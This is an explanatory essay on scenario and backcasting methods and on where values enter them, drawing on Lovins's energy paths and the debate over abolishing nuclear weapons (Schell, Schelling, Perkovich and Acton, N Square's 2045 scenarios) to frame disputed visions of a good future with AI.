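# Scenario methods and disputed visions of a good future with advanced AI

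## How scenarios describe a future and where values enter

A scenario is a structured, internally consistent account of how the future could unfold. Military planners, policy analysts and company strategists have written scenarios since the 1950s, and artificial intelligence (AI) researchers have recently begun to do so. In *Scenarios in Computing Research*, Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues (2025) searched ten years of papers in the Association for Computing Machinery's digital library and found 59 that used scenarios to explore an emerging technology. AI was the main subject of 21, and 20 of those appeared in 2022 or later.

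Many scenarios only describe where things might go, but some also describe a future to aim for. Choosing that future is difficult for AI because people who all want it to "go well" want different things. One person wants cured diseases and an end to drudgery, with machines running most of the economy. Another wants roughly today's society with better tools. A third would consider any world with superintelligence (AI that outperforms the best human experts at virtually every task) a failure. Planning has to start before they agree. A legislator weighing a rule on AI needs some description of the condition the rule should help bring about to judge whether it would be progress. People working on nuclear disarmament and climate policy faced this problem decades earlier and used their own methods for describing a desirable future.

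### Predictive, exploratory and normative scenarios

Börjeson and colleagues (2006), in *Scenario types and techniques*, sort scenarios by whether the user wants to know what will happen, what can happen, or how to reach a particular target. An electricity company could need all three types. To buy fuel for next winter, it needs a predictive scenario, which extends known trends and perhaps tests how much the forecast changes if the winter is cold. (Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener, two early scenario writers, would not have called this a scenario, but many practitioners do.) To decide whether to build a plant that will run for forty years, the company needs exploratory scenarios, usually several that differ widely, so that it can prepare for more than one outcome. If the government has ordered it to stop emitting carbon by a certain year, it needs a normative scenario, which starts from the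 target and shows how to get there.

The word "normative" is a little misleading here. Philosophers use it for claims about what ought to be the case, but in this typology a normative scenario describes a goal being met without implying that the goal is good, as Kishita, Höjer and Quist (2024) point out in *Consolidating backcasting*. An older scheme by Roy Amara, by contrast, had a category of "preferable" futures, which someone had to judge good. A normative scenario can therefore be built on a future that it recommends or on a target that someone else set. Climate modellers often work from a temperature limit that governments chose, whereas AI 2040, a scenario of a path to superintelligence, recommends the future it describes. This matters when someone objects to the goal, because anyone who recommends a future has to defend it, while the modellers can refer the critic to the governments.

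Values also enter exploratory scenarios, even though these don't recommend a future. Cynthia Selin, quoted by Barnett and colleagues, wrote that scenarios are in the end "always selective and political". For example, the British government's Foresight programme built four futures by crossing two axes, one running from community to consumerist values and the other from autonomous to interdependent government. In *The Tyndall decarbonisation scenarios—Part I*, Mander, Bows and colleagues (2008) objected that the ends of these axes are not opposites. The same person can hold both community and consumerist values, and someone with "deep green" convictions may want little to do with their neighbours. Although the programme recommended none of the four futures, an assumption about which values go together had already determined which ones officials would consider.

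### Working backwards from a goal

The best-known way to build a normative scenario is backcasting, which starts from a desired future and works backwards to the steps that would lead to it. It grew out of arguments over American energy policy after the oil shocks of the 1970s. *Energy Strategy* (Lovins, 1976) described two paths the United States could follow over the next fifty years. The "hard" path extended existing federal policy and would have given the country 450 to 800 nuclear reactors and 1,000 to 1,600 new coal mines by 2000. On the "soft" path, renewable sources matched to local needs would supply virtually all energy by 2025.

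Lovins arrived at the soft path by working backwards from its end point. A country that lives on sun, wind and plant fuels in 2025 cannot have let its energy demand grow as official projections assumed, from about 75 quadrillion British thermal units a year in 1976 to between 130 and 170 in 2000. Lovins therefore sketched a demand of about 95 in 2000, followed by a slow decline, which required roughly doubling the efficiency of American energy use by about the turn of the century. Renewable sources would take decades to grow, so Lovins proposed small, cleaner coal burners and the use of waste heat in the meantime. This equipment had to suit whatever came after it. For example, a neighbourhood hot-water tank heated at first by a coal burner could later be heated by solar collectors. Money and skilled labour spent on giant power stations would not be available for any of this, so the soft path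 required the country to stop that spending at once. Lovins thought that planners who moved forward "one power station at a time" would never have noticed such a path.

The 2025 figure was no forecast. Lovins called the curve illustrative and expected later generations to settle the details.

John Robinson, a Canadian researcher, turned this style of reasoning into a procedure and gave it its name. *Energy backcasting* (1982) proposed that analysts set policy goals and then determine how to meet them. Robinson (1990), in *Futures under glass*, took the method beyond energy to environment and development problems, over periods of 20 to 100 years. Kishita and colleagues list the steps of the 1990 version, which look like this for a country that wants to change its energy supply:

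1. Determine the objectives of the study, including what decision it should inform.
2. Specify goals, constraints and targets. "Cleaner energy" becomes a number and a year, and the analysts write down what the route may not involve.
3. Describe the present system: who uses how much energy, and where it comes from.
4. Specify the exogenous variables, meaning the things that the analysts take as given, such as population growth.
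5. Carry out the scenario analysis, which describes a future system that meets the targets and connects it with the present.
6. Carry out the impact analysis, which works out what this future would do to the economy, to society and to the environment.

A scenario's end state is the lasting condition it reaches, and its pathway is the dated sequence of changes that leads there from the present.

Working backwards also tests whether the desired future is physically feasible, which is one of the method's stated purposes in Robinson's definition, reproduced by the consultancy The Cynefin Co. Robinson saw another advantage over forecasting, which Sustainability Methods' *Visioning & Backcasting* quotes from the 1982 paper: a backcast is less likely to become obsolete as soon as people respond to it. If a forecast of rapidly rising electricity demand prompts a government to insulate houses, demand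 stops rising so fast and the forecast is wrong, whereas a backcast includes the insulation from the start.

Wilson, Tansey and LeRoy (2006), in *Integrating Backcasting & Decision Analytic Approaches to Policy Formulation*, complain that backcasting studies often have only a weak link to present policy. They also note that some analysts draw the pathway forward from today, with the end point in mind, instead of working back from the future. Mander and colleagues found only two earlier sets of British energy scenarios that used backcasting, and both described 2050 without fully describing the transition to it.

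### Where values enter

Lovins was unusually frank in saying that energy policy rests on "real but tacit choices of personal values". In a backcasting study, such choices enter at four places, and only the choice of goal is easy to spot.

Official American plans in 1976 aimed for steady growth in energy consumption and low oil imports. Lovins aimed for a society that lives on renewable energy and controls its energy supply locally. Calculation could not have settled which goal to adopt, because it starts only after someone has chosen one. Wilson and colleagues observe that the vision at the end of a backcast reflects the values of the people who helped make it. Kishita and colleagues mention that a study may start from a goal without stating why it is preferable, or for whom.

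Values also enter through the choice of words. Lovins called the technologies he favoured "soft", meaning "flexible, resilient, sustainable and benign". He called the rival technologies "hard", and remarked that the path which relied on them was hard in both senses. A reader who accepts these labels has already partly agreed with him. Opponents saw this and used the word "soft" against him. *Soft vs hard energy paths*, a collection of ten critical essays on Lovins's article, includes one subtitled "A Path Too Soft to Travel".

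Words that everybody likes do more harm than loaded words, because they can hide a disagreement completely, while loaded words are at least easy to notice. Almost anyone would accept "humans stay in control" as part of a good future with AI, but people who accept it could be appalled by the futures others take it to describe. Suppose that AI systems help to run a country's budget. Control could mean that ministers take the daily decisions and the AI only advises them. It could mean that the AI writes and carries out the budget unless parliament vetoes it. Or it could mean only that voters consented once, years ago, to leave the budget to the AI, and nobody has changed the arrangement since. A handover is the point in a scenario at which humans give AI systems final say over some decisions. A handover of the budget would end control if control means taking the daily decisions, but if it only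 requires consent, the handover has already happened and humans are still officially in control.

Constraints on the route are harder to notice, since they often look like technical assumptions. Lovins excluded nuclear power from the soft path partly because of the centralised, heavily guarded energy economy that would come with it, and wrote that this would make nuclear power unattractive even if it were clean, safe and cheap. Lovins also ruled out coercion, and wanted to get roofs insulated through tax incentives and education, without criminal penalties. Mander and colleagues placed only one explicit constraint on the energy system, a 60% cut in British carbon dioxide emissions between 1990 and 2050. They allowed consumption in 2050 to range from about half the then-current level to nearly double it. They also kept nuclear power among the options, so a nuclear-powered Britain that Lovins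 would have rejected could meet their constraint.

Omissions are the hardest of all to see, and the same British target contains one. The 60% figure did not cover international aviation and shipping, because governments had never agreed on how to divide those emissions among countries. Nobody had to argue for exempting flights, because their emissions were already missing from the national inventory on which the target was based. Government analysts put the aviation part alone at 14 to 21 million tonnes of carbon a year by 2050. Britain could therefore have met its target without doing its fair share to stabilise carbon dioxide in the atmosphere, which was the target's purpose. Probably nobody intended this, but the omission still benefited airlines, shipping companies and the people who fly.

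### Disagreements about facts and about values

People who dispute a scenario usually disagree partly about how the world works and partly about what they want from it. Lovins estimated that new nuclear electricity would need $200,000 to $300,000 of investment to deliver the energy of one extra barrel of oil a day, while heating buildings entirely with solar energy would need about $50,000 to $60,000. Engineers can check these figures, but better cost data won't settle whether it is worth paying more for energy that a neighbourhood can manage by itself, because that depends on what people value.

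One way to separate disputes about facts from disputes about values is to assume that both sides accept the same facts and see what they still disagree about. Lovins did this in public by granting, for the sake of argument, that nuclear power was safe and economic, and still rejecting it. The same test works for the AI budget. Whether members of parliament can spot a bad budget in time to veto it is a factual question that people could investigate by running trials. If the trials showed that the AI's budgets were reliably better than anything parliament produces, some people would give up the veto and others would keep it, and further trials would not resolve their disagreement.

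Beliefs and values are rarely this easy to separate, because they tend to be linked in a worldview, a set of beliefs about how the world works and values about how it should be run. That link can bias judgement. In Lovins's essay, the small, local technologies he prefers on political grounds also turn out to be cheaper, safer and quicker to build. This may be true, but it is convenient, and a reader who doesn't share his politics has good reason to double-check the costs. Readers have the same reason to check the claims of anyone who dislikes regulation and also finds that the risks of AI are small.

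Trying to separate disputes about facts from disputes about values is still useful because they need different remedies. Evidence can narrow a dispute about facts, and backcasting supplies some of that evidence by testing whether a route to a given future is coherent. A dispute about values needs a bargain, a vote, or a goal modest enough for both sides to accept.

### Four questions to ask of any chosen future

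The same four questions apply to every attempt to describe a good outcome for nuclear disarmament, climate policy or AI, even though the three have little in common technically.

1. Who chose the future? It could be a government, a handful of experts, or the stakeholders, meaning the people, groups and states with an interest in which future comes about. Taking part comes in degrees. Barnett and colleagues use a scale that runs from consulting people, through including them and collaborating with them, to letting them own the project.
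2. How do the authors specify the future, and how could anyone measure whether it has arrived? An emissions figure is easy to check, provided that it counts all the emissions. "Humans stay in control" is impossible to check until somebody picks a meaning.
3. How do the authors build the route? Some work backwards from the goal and some forwards from the present, and a few leave the route out. What they forbid along the way belongs here as well.
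4. What happened when people disagreed?

A lack of open disagreement proves very little, because people don't object to the omission of futures they have never seen. Mander and colleagues worried that British officials had used the Foresight futures so often that the approach had become "hard-wired" into policy. They wrote that stakeholders who saw the same four futures in study after study might understandably believe these were the only credible ones.

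## What a world without nuclear weapons would have to look like

Zero nuclear weapons is about as clear an end state as anyone has proposed. It is a number, so inspectors could in principle check it, which nobody can do with a goal like "humans stay in control". Almost every country has also joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which took effect in 1970 and obliges its members to negotiate towards nuclear disarmament.

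A count of zero warheads leaves out most of what a government would want to know before giving up its last one. People would still know how to make a bomb, so a country that had dismantled its whole arsenal could be three weeks or ten years away from having a new one. Its neighbours would feel safer if it needed ten years.

Jonathan Schell, an American journalist, worked through this problem in *The Abolition* (1984). The problem returned to the centre of policy debate after January 2007, when four American statesmen, including Henry Kissinger and the former senator Sam Nunn, called in the *Wall Street Journal* for a world free of nuclear weapons. In *Abolishing Nuclear Weapons*, a paper first published in 2008, Perkovich and Acton (2009) examined how states could verify and enforce a ban. They wrote that no nuclear-weapon state employed even one person full time to work out what decommissioning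 all its weapons would take. In 2009 the physicist Sidney Drell and the former ambassador James Goodby published *A World Without Nuclear Weapons: End-State Issues*, about what would come after the last warhead was eliminated.

Drell (2010), in *Working toward a world without nuclear weapons*, defended planning the last step while thousands of warheads remain, arguing that countries will not commit seriously to a goal unless they understand it well enough to find it credible. This is close to the reasoning behind backcasting. Ernesto Zedillo, a former president of Mexico, titled part of a reply to Perkovich and Acton "The Value of Working Backward From the Solution".

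### What states would keep

Schell proposed "weaponless deterrence", in which the surviving knowledge of how to build nuclear weapons, usually the main objection to abolition, would keep abolition stable. Nuclear-armed states would give up their weapons but keep production plants, trained workers and stockpiles of fissile material (the uranium or plutonium that explodes in a bomb) nearly ready for use. If one state attempted a breakout, rebuilding its weapons in defiance of the ban, the others could rebuild theirs within weeks, so no state would gain much by trying.

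Perkovich and Acton distinguish such "virtual arsenals" from a slower "surge capability", which would need months. Drell also expected rebuilding to take months or longer, whereas a launch can now follow the decision within minutes. Drell and Goodby asked how much infrastructure a country would need to rebuild a deterrent in time, and which activities, plants and components a treaty should limit or forbid. Goodby (2010) suggested in *A world without nuclear weapons* that states keep a monitored capability to rebuild, within agreed limits and for an agreed period.

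Politics alone would probably make countries keep some ability to rebuild nuclear weapons. In a democracy, opposition parties could easily attack a government that gave up its last weapons with no way of getting them back. South Africa, the only country to have scrapped an arsenal it built itself, did so in secret.

Ordinary nuclear power is part of the infrastructure too. By Drell's figures, a reactor supplying one gigawatt of electricity burns about 1,000 kilograms of uranium-235 a year, while a simple bomb of the Hiroshima type needs about 50 kilograms of highly enriched uranium. Reactor fuel is only about 4% uranium-235 and bomb fuel about 90%, but most of the enrichment work goes into the first few per cent, and continuing to bomb grade takes only about 40% more. An enrichment plant that can fuel one reactor could in principle supply several bombs.

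Abolition would therefore require more of countries that have never had nuclear weapons. Perkovich and Acton expected that every state with reactors, enrichment plants, uranium reserves or even transshipment ports would have to accept more intrusive inspections than it does today.

Knowledge is harder to regulate than plants, but it may not last as long as people suppose. The sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi found evidence that bomb-making depends partly on tacit skills, such as a machinist's, that workers learn on the job and cannot get from a manual. If the former nuclear powers stopped training successors, these skills would die out with the last generation that had them, and later engineers would have to rediscover them. That would put all countries on a more equal footing, but it would also end Schell's deterrent, which depends on keeping the skills alive. New Paradigms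 Forum's *Nuclear Weapons Reconstitution and its Discontents* lists this loss of skills among the practical difficulties of staying able to rebuild, along with keeping delivery systems and deciding how large the rebuilt arsenal should be.

### Inspection and enforcement

In Goodby's sketch of a route to zero nuclear weapons, Russia and the United States would first cut their deployed warheads to between 200 and 500 each, while China, France and Britain accepted ceilings below 200 and India, Israel and Pakistan froze their arsenals. All of them would then take their remaining weapons out of deployment and reduce their reserves to between 50 and 100 each. They would pause there to assess progress before going further. By then, inspectors should have practised searching for hidden warheads, and states should have made progress on regional disputes and on limiting conventional forces. Goodby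 expected verification to get easier along the way, because inspectors would learn how much fissile material each country had ever produced, and so how many warheads it could have made.

Thomas Schelling, an economist who had helped shape the theory of nuclear deterrence, was less hopeful. In *A world without nuclear weapons?*, Schelling (2009) wrote that enough plutonium for a bomb would fit in a refrigerator's freezing compartment or could sit under water at the bottom of a well. A government hiding some would have little to fear except a whistle-blower.

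Inspection could also weaken weaponless deterrence. Inspectors who check that the permitted plants are not making bombs also reveal where the plants are, and a rival with good conventional weapons could then destroy them. Schell proposed dispersing the plants once rearmament began, but that might be too late.

Somebody must then act on what the inspectors find. The obvious enforcer is the United Nations Security Council, whose five permanent members can each veto a decision. Perkovich and Acton thought India was unlikely to accept an arrangement in which China had a veto and India did not, so it might demand a permanent seat with a veto in exchange for giving up its arsenal. A separate body without vetoes could contradict the Council. Automatic penalties would avoid the vote, but governments dislike promising in advance to punish a country that can retaliate. Perkovich and Acton concluded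 that the powerful states would probably keep their discretion, and that no nuclear-armed state would give up its last weapons unless it trusted the enforcement in the cases that worried it most.

In *The Power of Abolition*, a response to their paper, Schell noticed that they had left out the hardest case, a violation by a great power. If Russia rearmed, Schell wrote, no country could stop it except by returning to nuclear weapons. Rebuilding them is therefore the last resort of a disarmed world, whether or not the treaty provides for it. Michael O'Hanlon, in a 2012 Brookings text, wanted clear rules on how major powers might consider rearming after a violation.

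### How much warning is enough

Whether the ability to rebuild deters anyone depends on timing. Suppose that state A secretly starts to rebuild and needs *a* months to finish its first weapons. State B notices after *d* months, starts at once and needs *b* months. A has weapons from month *a* and B has them from month *d* + *b*, so A alone is armed for

*d* + *b* − *a* months.

If both need six months and B notices after two, A finishes in month six and B in month eight, which gives A a monopoly of two months. Changing the assumptions changes the danger:

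| Case | *a* | *b* | *d* | Months from B's noticing to A's first weapons | Months A alone is armed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both need six months | 6 | 6 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Both need one month | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 (A is already armed) | 2 |
| B notices sooner | 6 | 6 | ½ | 5½ | ½ |
| A has hidden fissile material | 3 | 6 | 2 | 1 | 5 |
| B has kept better plants | 6 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 0 (B finishes first) |

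When both states need the same time to build a weapon, A's monopoly lasts as long as B takes to notice what A is doing. Slowing both states down does not shorten the monopoly, but it leaves more time to respond in other ways. In the first case, B and its allies have four months to demand access, impose sanctions or bomb A's plants before A has a weapon. In the second case, A has a weapon before B notices.

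By this calculation, a slow capability is safer than the fast one Schell had in mind. But the calculation doesn't account for countries that now rely on an ally's nuclear weapons for protection. Perkovich and Acton thought fast virtual arsenals might reassure these countries, so that they would not seek their own weapons, but were not sure slow ones would.

The calculation also treats a state as becoming armed at a single moment. Schelling had argued in 1976 that "having the bomb" means having a schedule of how many weapons, of what yield, a government could produce by what date. State A is much weaker with one warhead than with thirty. The calculation also assumes that A leaves B's plants alone during those two months, which Schelling saw no reason to expect.

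### Schelling's objection and the abolitionists' reply

Schelling complained that hardly anyone had asked why a world without nuclear weapons should be safer than a world with some. He worried most about war. There were no nuclear weapons in 1939, and governments at war invented, built and used them within six years. In another major war, governments would start from known designs. Every responsible government would have to assume that the others would begin rebuilding as soon as war looked likely, so it would have to begin as well.

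The first state to build nuclear weapons could attack its rivals' plants, or threaten to do so unless they let in its inspectors, while it kept adding to its own stock. State A has a reason to strike quickly because its monopoly ends after two months. State B can work this out too, so it would be dangerous for State B to wait until it is certain that State A has started building. A false alarm could start the race even if nobody had planned to break the ban.

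The United States took a couple of decades to learn how to protect its nuclear forces against a surprise attack, and Schelling did not want to give up the resulting calm. He expected that in a world without nuclear weapons, perhaps a dozen countries would have hair-trigger plans to rebuild them and lists of each other's nuclear facilities to attack. "It would be a nervous world," he wrote. Michael Quinlan, a former head of the British defence ministry's civil service, also thought that virtual arsenals would be less stable in the long run than a few small, low-profile real ones.

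Bollfrass (2009), in *Freezer Burn, Part II*, replied for the abolitionists. Drawing on the writer Ward Wilson, Bollfrass argued that nuclear weapons are good at destroying cities but that destroying cities has never won a war. If so, a handful of new warheads would be worth less than Schelling supposed, and a government would weigh the drawbacks before it joined a race to rearm. Bollfrass added that only the United States and Russia could conceivably hide enough material to stay close to a weapon, and that the world would not have disarmed unless relations between those two had improved and there was a robust system for enforcing the ban.

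This last argument is weak because it assumes that states have already solved the problems that would make a disarmed world dangerous. Perkovich and Acton had called that approach inadequate the year before. Relations can also worsen again after everyone has signed. The point about a handful of warheads is better, though a government can be terrified of losing a city even if it doesn't believe that bombing cities wins wars.

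Schell's own defence is more convincing because he accepted that a world without nuclear weapons would carry large risks. He asked readers to weigh them against the risks of a world in which the weapons keep spreading. A race to rebuild weapons would be dangerous, but it would take months, whereas a launch on a false warning takes minutes. Which risks are greater depends on how often disarmed states would start such races and how long existing arsenals can go without a war or an accident, and nobody has a good estimate of either.

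### Stopping short of zero

People who disagree about abolishing nuclear weapons may still agree on part of the way there. Nunn compared abolition to climbing a mountain, with a "base camp" to reach before anyone attempts the summit. The philosopher William MacAskill has proposed aiming for a similar waystation with AI, an intermediate condition worth reaching even if people disagree about the final destination. In the Brookings text, O'Hanlon liked Nunn's image but added that the climbers must also be safe on the way to the camp and should not commit too soon to one route to the top.

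The best-known proposal for an intermediate stage on the way to abolition came from the International Commission on Nuclear Non-proliferation and Disarmament, led by Gareth Evans and Yoriko Kawaguchi, former foreign ministers of Australia and Japan. Its members included Zedillo and the former Norwegian prime minister Gro Harlem Brundtland, who both belong to The Elders (The Elders, 2025). The commission's 2009 report, *Eliminating Nuclear Threats*, proposed a "minimization point" for 2025. The world would then have no more than 2,000 warheads, with the United States and Russia at 500 each and no increases elsewhere. All nuclear-armed states would also have promised not to use nuclear weapons first and deployed their forces in a way that made the promise believable.

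The commission set a limit of 2,000 warheads for 2025 but no date for reaching zero, unlike Horizon 2045, a later project that aims to reach zero by 2045. The commission evidently thought it could foresee the conditions for reaching 2,000 but not those for reaching zero. Even so, the world has about 12,241 warheads, six times the 2025 limit, according to the estimate in Hiroshima Prefecture's annual report (2026).

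Failing to reach zero would not show that abolition was a bad goal. The Brazilian diplomat Achilles Zaluar, who also replied to Perkovich and Acton, argued that going from thousands of prominent weapons to a few hundred in the background would bring many of the benefits of abolition without its alleged dangers. Most of the difficulties Schelling raised arise only at or near zero, since a country with 200 well-protected warheads does not have to win a race to rebuild. But small arsenals create another problem, because a few dozen hidden warheads matter far more when every other country has only a few dozen.

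### Deterrence as security and as injustice

Many countries without nuclear weapons are not content with a "base camp", a stage of deep reductions that leaves open whether the remaining weapons will ever be eliminated. Perkovich and Acton, in *What's Next?*, expected these countries to welcome reductions but still object if the nuclear powers meant to keep the rest of their weapons indefinitely. If the objection is that some states claim a right to nuclear weapons that they deny to others, cutting the number from 12,000 to 2,000 does not resolve it.

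Defenders of deterrence have a moral case as well as a military one. Frank Miller, a former American defence official, argued that nuclear weapons restrain great powers from attacking each other and make up for weaker conventional forces. A country that has relied on this protection fears that without it, it would face invasion and occupation, which are also injustices. But Takaya Suto and Hirofumi Tosaki, two Japanese analysts, warned that states could use the demand for guaranteed stability as a pretext for never disarming.

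The dispute is partly factual. The British strategist Lawrence Freedman favoured abolition because he found it hard to believe that sixty years of restraint would last another sixty. If everyone knew that deterrence would never fail, his argument would no longer hold, but people who think it wrong to threaten millions of civilians would still object, as would governments that resent the unequal rights. If everyone knew instead that a disarmed world would be just as peaceful, little of Miller's case would remain.

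The demand for equality also affects how a disarmed world would work. In February 2008 about 100 people from 29 countries met in Oslo to discuss the proposal for a nuclear-free world. Drell reported that they supported it on condition that it led to a "level playing field", without one tier of countries that may have nuclear weapons or enrich uranium and another that may not. Weaponless deterrence would leave the former nuclear powers weeks from a bomb and most other countries years away. Many governments want disarmament partly to limit the United States' power to intervene abroad, but an American virtual arsenal would preserve some of that power. Perkovich and Acton thought that such governments might accept virtual arsenals for a limited time, as a further step in disarmament.

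The legal argument is about Article VI of the NPT, which commits every party "to pursue negotiations in good faith" on nuclear disarmament. Bruno Tertrais, a French analyst, pointed out that the article sets no deadline and also calls for general disarmament, which countries without nuclear weapons have hardly achieved either. Zaluar countered that the International Court of Justice had ruled that nuclear disarmament is an obligation in its own right. In 2000 the recognised nuclear powers gave an "unequivocal undertaking" to eliminate their arsenals, but in 2005 France and the United States refused to reaffirm it. Freedman was troubled less by a broken promise than by the impression of "cynical disdain" the nuclear powers gave by insisting that everyone else keep strictly to the treaty.

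In 2017, 122 countries adopted the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which bans the weapons outright. It took effect in January 2021, and 99 countries had signed or ratified it by 2025, slightly more than half of those eligible, according to *One Year In* (Sanders-Zakre and Shelden, 2026). Schell had imagined a legal ban as the last step, after the weapons were gone, but the treaty's supporters put it near the beginning. Sanders-Zakre and Shelden, who work for the campaign behind the treaty, call it the pathway to a world free of nuclear weapons. Its members have also used the security argument against deterrence, describing other countries' reliance on it as a threat to themselves.

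No nuclear-armed state has joined the ban. Kimball, in *An Action Agenda for Renewing Action On the NPT's Disarmament Pillar*, encourages countries to support it but notes that it cannot make up for the lack of negotiations among nuclear-armed states. That seems right, because the ban shows that most countries want to eliminate nuclear weapons and will say so in law, but they cannot dismantle other countries' warheads.

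### After New START

The last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear forces, New START, expired on 5 February 2026. It had capped each side at 1,550 deployed warheads and 700 deployed long-range missiles and bombers. In September 2025 the Russian president, Vladimir Putin, had offered to observe these limits for another year if the United States did the same. President Donald Trump said this sounded like a good idea, but the White House never accepted. When the NPT's review conference opened in late April 2026, Kimball reported that the two countries had no arms reduction talks under way or planned.

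Before the treaty lapsed, Kimball estimated in *Remarks by Daryl G. Kimball for the International Civil Society Forum* that without limits each side could go from about 1,550 deployed warheads to more than 3,000 by loading extra ones onto existing missiles and bombers. Hiroshima Prefecture found that military stockpiles were already growing, even though the world total was still falling as countries scrapped retired warheads. China had added about 100 warheads in a year. No country openly opposed the goal of a world without nuclear weapons.

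Trump has said he wants a new and better agreement that includes China. Goodby had expected New START's limits and inspection rules to give negotiators a framework for the deeper cuts that lead towards a base camp. Negotiators would now have to agree on a new framework first.

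## Two scenario exercises on ending nuclear weapons by 2045

Goodby's staged cuts and the Evans–Kawaguchi limit of 2,000 warheads are steps for governments that have already decided to disarm. Two American projects have used scenarios to explore what could lead governments to that decision. Both chose 2045, a century after the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, as the year for reaching zero nuclear weapons.

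### Five routes to the same goal

The futurist Jamais Cascio wrote the first set of scenarios in 2015 with N Square, an initiative that five American foundations had started to bring people from other fields into disarmament work. *Crossroads* tells five stories in the form of a magazine dated September 2045, whose articles look back on how the world got rid of nuclear weapons. A commentary after each story discusses what the outcome depends on and how things could go worse. Cascio and N Square treated elimination as a goal governments had already agreed on, and varied only how it was achieved.

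| Scenario | What moves governments | Harm along the way | Situation in 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Jammu Disaster | A warhead explodes in an Indian city and the whole world sees the pictures | About 40,000 people die in the blast and almost 100,000 in the panic | Officially zero, with perhaps up to 100 hidden warheads |
| Emergency Management | A new climate agency takes on nuclear weapons | Repeated climate disasters | Other nuclear states have agreed to disarm, but the US and Russia have not clearly done so |
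| Bigger Problems | Climate breakdown brings the US, Russia and China close to war | More than 25 wars at once and 500 million refugees | The three powers are dismantling their arsenals |
| Sticks & Stones | Other weapons make nuclear ones obsolete | An arms race in space | No nuclear weapons, but equally destructive ones in space |
| Diplomatic Fade | Decades of small agreements | Several nuclear crises, but no nuclear war | Officially zero, though states can probably rebuild quickly |

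In "The Jammu Disaster", a 12.3-kiloton warhead explodes in 2027 in the centre of Jammu, about 20 miles from the Pakistani city of Sialkot. The official inquiry blames faulty safety hardware in an Indian weapon that was in transit, but most people don't believe it. Relations between India and Pakistan happen to be calm, and both armies are so confused that neither goes on full alert for nearly half an hour. Both governments fall after it emerges that the two countries had secretly deployed small warheads in the region.

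Cascio thought that even this would probably not be enough to change policy around the world. In the story, the amount of documentation makes the difference. Phones, small drones and satellites record every square metre of the area. Fitness trackers that go dead all at once show the shape of the blast, and others record the failing vital signs of trapped survivors. "This Could Be Us" becomes a common caption, and protesters interrupt rallies throughout the American presidential campaign of 2028. Britain, India and Pakistan are the first to give up their weapons, and by 2040 every acknowledged nuclear state has made elimination its policy.

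In a darker version, the explosion starts a short war between India and Pakistan that kills millions. To avoid that war, the Indian government has to work out quickly that neither Pakistan nor China attacked India. The commentary therefore recommends preparations such as constant tracking of every warhead, laboratories that can identify where a bomb came from, and reliable communication lines to Islamabad and Beijing.

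Because Cascio fixed the ending in advance, the route can look more likely than it is. For the accident to lead to abolition, India has to hold back, the secret warheads have to discredit both governments rather than rally people behind them, and the pictures have to frighten other countries into disarming rather than building more weapons. If, for illustration, each of these had an independent 50% chance, only one such accident in eight would lead to abolition. The same bias affects any set of scenarios with a fixed goal, because the author keeps only the stories that reach it.

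### An institution in place of a disaster

In "Emergency Management", aid organisations, insurers and a group of states set up a Global Emergency Management Directorate in 2027 to deal with climate disasters. Companies and charities have a say in it alongside governments. In the early 2030s, the United States and China each plan to cool the planet by blocking some sunlight. Each sees the other's plan as a threat, and both begin to discuss the technology in military terms. The directorate's members file many cases at the World Court, while insurers and activists sue in American courts, until both countries accept limits set by an independent panel of experts.

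This success gives the directorate enough standing to announce in 2041 that it will take on dismantling nuclear weapons. European countries take the lead and India agrees to dismantle its arsenal. China and Pakistan follow within two years. By 2044 only the United States and Russia are holding out, and both are suffering some of their worst climate disasters yet. The directorate never officially withholds help from them, but it clearly hints that it might. Cascio acknowledges that the story ends without a clear declaration by either country, and these two own most of the world's warheads.

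"Bigger Problems" describes roughly what happens in the same world if nobody builds the directorate. The three great powers experiment separately with climate technology and blame each other for the droughts and floods of 2042. The United States tests a nuclear weapon in 2043, and officials talk openly of war within 12 to 18 months. Then the three leaders meet at a research station in Greenland, argue for almost a week, and go home and order their arsenals dismantled. According to the commentary, effective institutions could have turned this story into "Emergency Management", while an accident like the one at Jammu would almost certainly have widened the conflict.

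A few of the scenarios' early steps can already be compared with real events. In "Emergency Management", a core group of states completes a treaty banning nuclear weapons, and more than 100 countries have joined it by 2040, none of them nuclear-armed. The real ban treaty had almost as many members and signatories by 2025, also without a nuclear-armed state. "Diplomatic Fade", the only route that needs no disaster, crisis or new technology, required all members of the NPT to agree in 2024 to a pledge not to use nuclear weapons first, but they did not agree to one.

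### What counts as success

Two of the five routes involve mass death. Lovins ruled out coercion as a way to reach his soft path, but Cascio set no such limit on what a route may involve. That is reasonable if the purpose is to prepare people for shocks, since people don't choose accidents. But it would be a mistake to treat all five stories as options, because a diplomat can work towards a no-first-use pledge but not towards an explosion in Jammu. The deaths in Jammu are also caused by nuclear weapons, not by disarmament, so the story is partly an argument against waiting to disarm.

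The scenarios end with different kinds of "elimination". In "Sticks & Stones", China puts tungsten rods the size of telephone poles into orbit, each able to hit a target with the force of 10 to 20 kilotons and no fallout, and the United States prepares to steer asteroids at the Earth. Nuclear weapons are gone, but countries still threaten each other with mass destruction. Cascio wrote that whether this scenario is optimistic depends on whether the goal was to abolish certain weapons or to create a world that would never consider using them. "Diplomatic Fade" ends with something like Schell's weaponless deterrence. According to the commentary, a first strike would have no conceivable use if weapons were kept ready to assemble. Schelling disputed that idea when he warned of a race to rebuild.

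### The three horizons

N Square founded Horizon 2045 in 2019 with the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), which Sam Nunn co-founded, and the Center for Complexity at the Rhode Island School of Design. They planned it as a 25-year effort. Isabelle Williams, who leads the project at NTI, told Al-Shakarchi in *Horizon 2045* that 2045 leaves enough time to design an alternative to nuclear deterrence but is close enough to feel urgent.

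The project's method comes from the International Futures Forum, a group of foresight practitioners. Horizon 2045's *Theory of Change*, which covers its work from 2019 to 2021, describes three "horizons". The first is the present system, which no longer fits its circumstances but has parts worth keeping. The second is a set of experiments that lead from the present system to the third horizon, the future people want. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, for example, belongs to the present system. It has never entered into force, but its network of 337 monitoring facilities already works. The future the project wants is a world that prevents nuclear war by controlling nuclear technology instead of threatening retaliation. An experiment in the second horizon might build on existing monitoring by having citizens help check whether their own governments are keeping a disarmament agreement.

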